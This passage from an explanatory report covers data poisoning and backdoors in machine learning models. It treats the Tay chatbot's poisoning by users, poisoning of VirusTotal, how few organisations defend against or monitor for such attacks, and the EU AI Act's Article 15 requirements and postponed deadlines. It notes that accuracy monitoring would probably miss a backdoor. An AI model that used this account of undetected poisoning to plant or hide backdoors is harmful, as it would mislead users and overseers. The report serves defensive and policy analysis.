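The clearest case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day. According to Raff and colleagues, Tay updated itself from live Twitter data without human approval, and users poisoned that data so that Tay posted racist messages. The attack took hardly any expertise. Raff and colleagues think that checking incoming data and reviewing updates would have greatly reduced the risk, at much lower cost than building a robust version of Tay. They left Tay out of their review of real attacks because people carried out the attack by hand.

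Attackers have also poisoned VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it labelled harmless files as malicious. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites this as evidence that poisoning happens in practice, but doesn't report that it interrupted the service.

Some models have been taken out of use without any attack, because their owners couldn't cleanly remove data from them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, not just the photos themselves.

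There seems to be no public case in which poisoned data delayed or ended the release of a large language model. AI companies held back several models in late 2026, but for other or unspecified safety reasons:

- OpenAI decided in September not to release Astra 6.1 because it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) describes this as a postponement.
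- Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and allowed only limited access, as reported in AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure that it meets safety standards, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

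These decisions show that companies will accept substantial delays for safety. We can learn little from them about how often poisoning occurs, since a company that found poisoning before a release could fix it quietly.

### Why organisations rarely adopt defences

Many organisations cannot make even a rough estimate. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build machine learning systems or prepare data for them. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning models. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

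Most of them tested models only with ordinary measures of accuracy, which Mink and colleagues point out are unrelated to how vulnerable a model is. Some monitored accuracy after deployment. Monitoring might reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but only after the poisoning has done some harm, and it would probably miss a backdoor.

Some interviewees overestimated the effort an attack takes. One thought an evasion attack would require breaking into their company's internal systems, even though outsiders could query its models through a public interface. Another, at a bank, expected the general security team to stop any attack, although a customer with ordinary access could extract data through the model's answers.

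Responsibility was also unclear. The data scientists often didn't know how other teams had collected or checked the training data, and several had no contact with the security team. One said of data supplied by a client, "We don't do much work on the data side". An organisation like this would struggle to work out when poisoned data had entered training, so it couldn't choose a safe checkpoint to return to. Appointing someone to record how data is collected and checked would cost far less than robust training.

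Even people who wanted defences lacked time, money and ready-made tools. An interviewee who worked on defence contracts thought that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. The shop in the example, which expects to lose about $200,000 a year to both attacks, would be right not to spend that much. Another interviewee said that a bank wouldn't accept any loss of accuracy, because lower accuracy would directly lose it money.

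Raff and colleagues would agree that many of these organisations don't need robust models. But most of the interviewees had not estimated the risk, and deciding against a defence after estimating the risk is different from never having heard of the attack. The interviews are good evidence of which obstacles exist, but not of how common each one is. Mink and colleagues recruited the interviewees through a freelancing website, and they warn against generalising from such a small sample. The interviews also predate the widespread use of AI agents.

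### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these precautions for high-risk systems, which include many AI systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle. They must also withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance.

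Article 15 covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. This requirement covers persistence as well as effort, because detecting and resolving an attack shortens the harm. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but Article 15 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a deadline for removing a backdoor.

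The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and a clean checkpoint could be part of such a plan. It requires developers of systems that keep learning after release, as Tay did, to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but a backdoor may leave that figure unchanged.

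Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and want to bring their legal terms closer to those of machine learning research. Much will depend on the technical standards, which are late. Partly for that reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
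|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Providers may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

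The rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. New units of the same type and model are also exempt if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear whether retraining a model to remove poison would count as a significant change. If it does, a provider with an older system would have a reason to delay the repair.
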